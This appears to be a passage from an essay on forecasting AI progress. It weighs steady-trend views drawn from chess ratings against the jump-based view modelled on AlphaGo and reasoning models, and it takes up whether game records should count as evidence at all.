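People who expect steady gains can point to more than chess. joelbkr says that most believers in straight-line trends began as skeptics and changed their minds after the lines predicted AI progress better than their own guesses did. On this view, single techniques will level off and some years will be disappointing, as 2009 to 2012 were in chess, but large investments will keep producing new techniques to replace the old ones. The weakest part of this view is its reliance on investment, because AI spending can't grow for six decades as chess computing did. The view would also be much less convincing if a well-funded field stayed flat for as long as Go did before 2006.

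Others expect jumps and take AlphaGo as their model, since public ratings gave little warning of it until the final months. Reasoning models are a milder example, because they began with a one-off jump and then improved faster than earlier models. On this view, progress can jump without a jump in inputs if some combination of them suddenly works much better. The case for jumps is weaker because AlphaGo, its clearest example, was close to the earlier trend when measured in handicap stones. Christiano's side would add that a forecaster who knew a company's budget might have less reason to be surprised.

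A third group would draw little from games. The reader who raised the selection objection thinks that if people study chess only because it is easy to measure, the results are "likely useless" for forecasting AI. General-purpose models now have their own records, with different inputs, much faster growth and no final score that covers everything they do. But those records are short, and four curves that imply very different futures fit one of them equally well. Christiano replies that someone who learns the facts about many fields will usually forecast better than someone who dismisses each one as a special case. That is a reason to use chess as one case among several, but not to favor it over direct evidence about AI when the two disagree.
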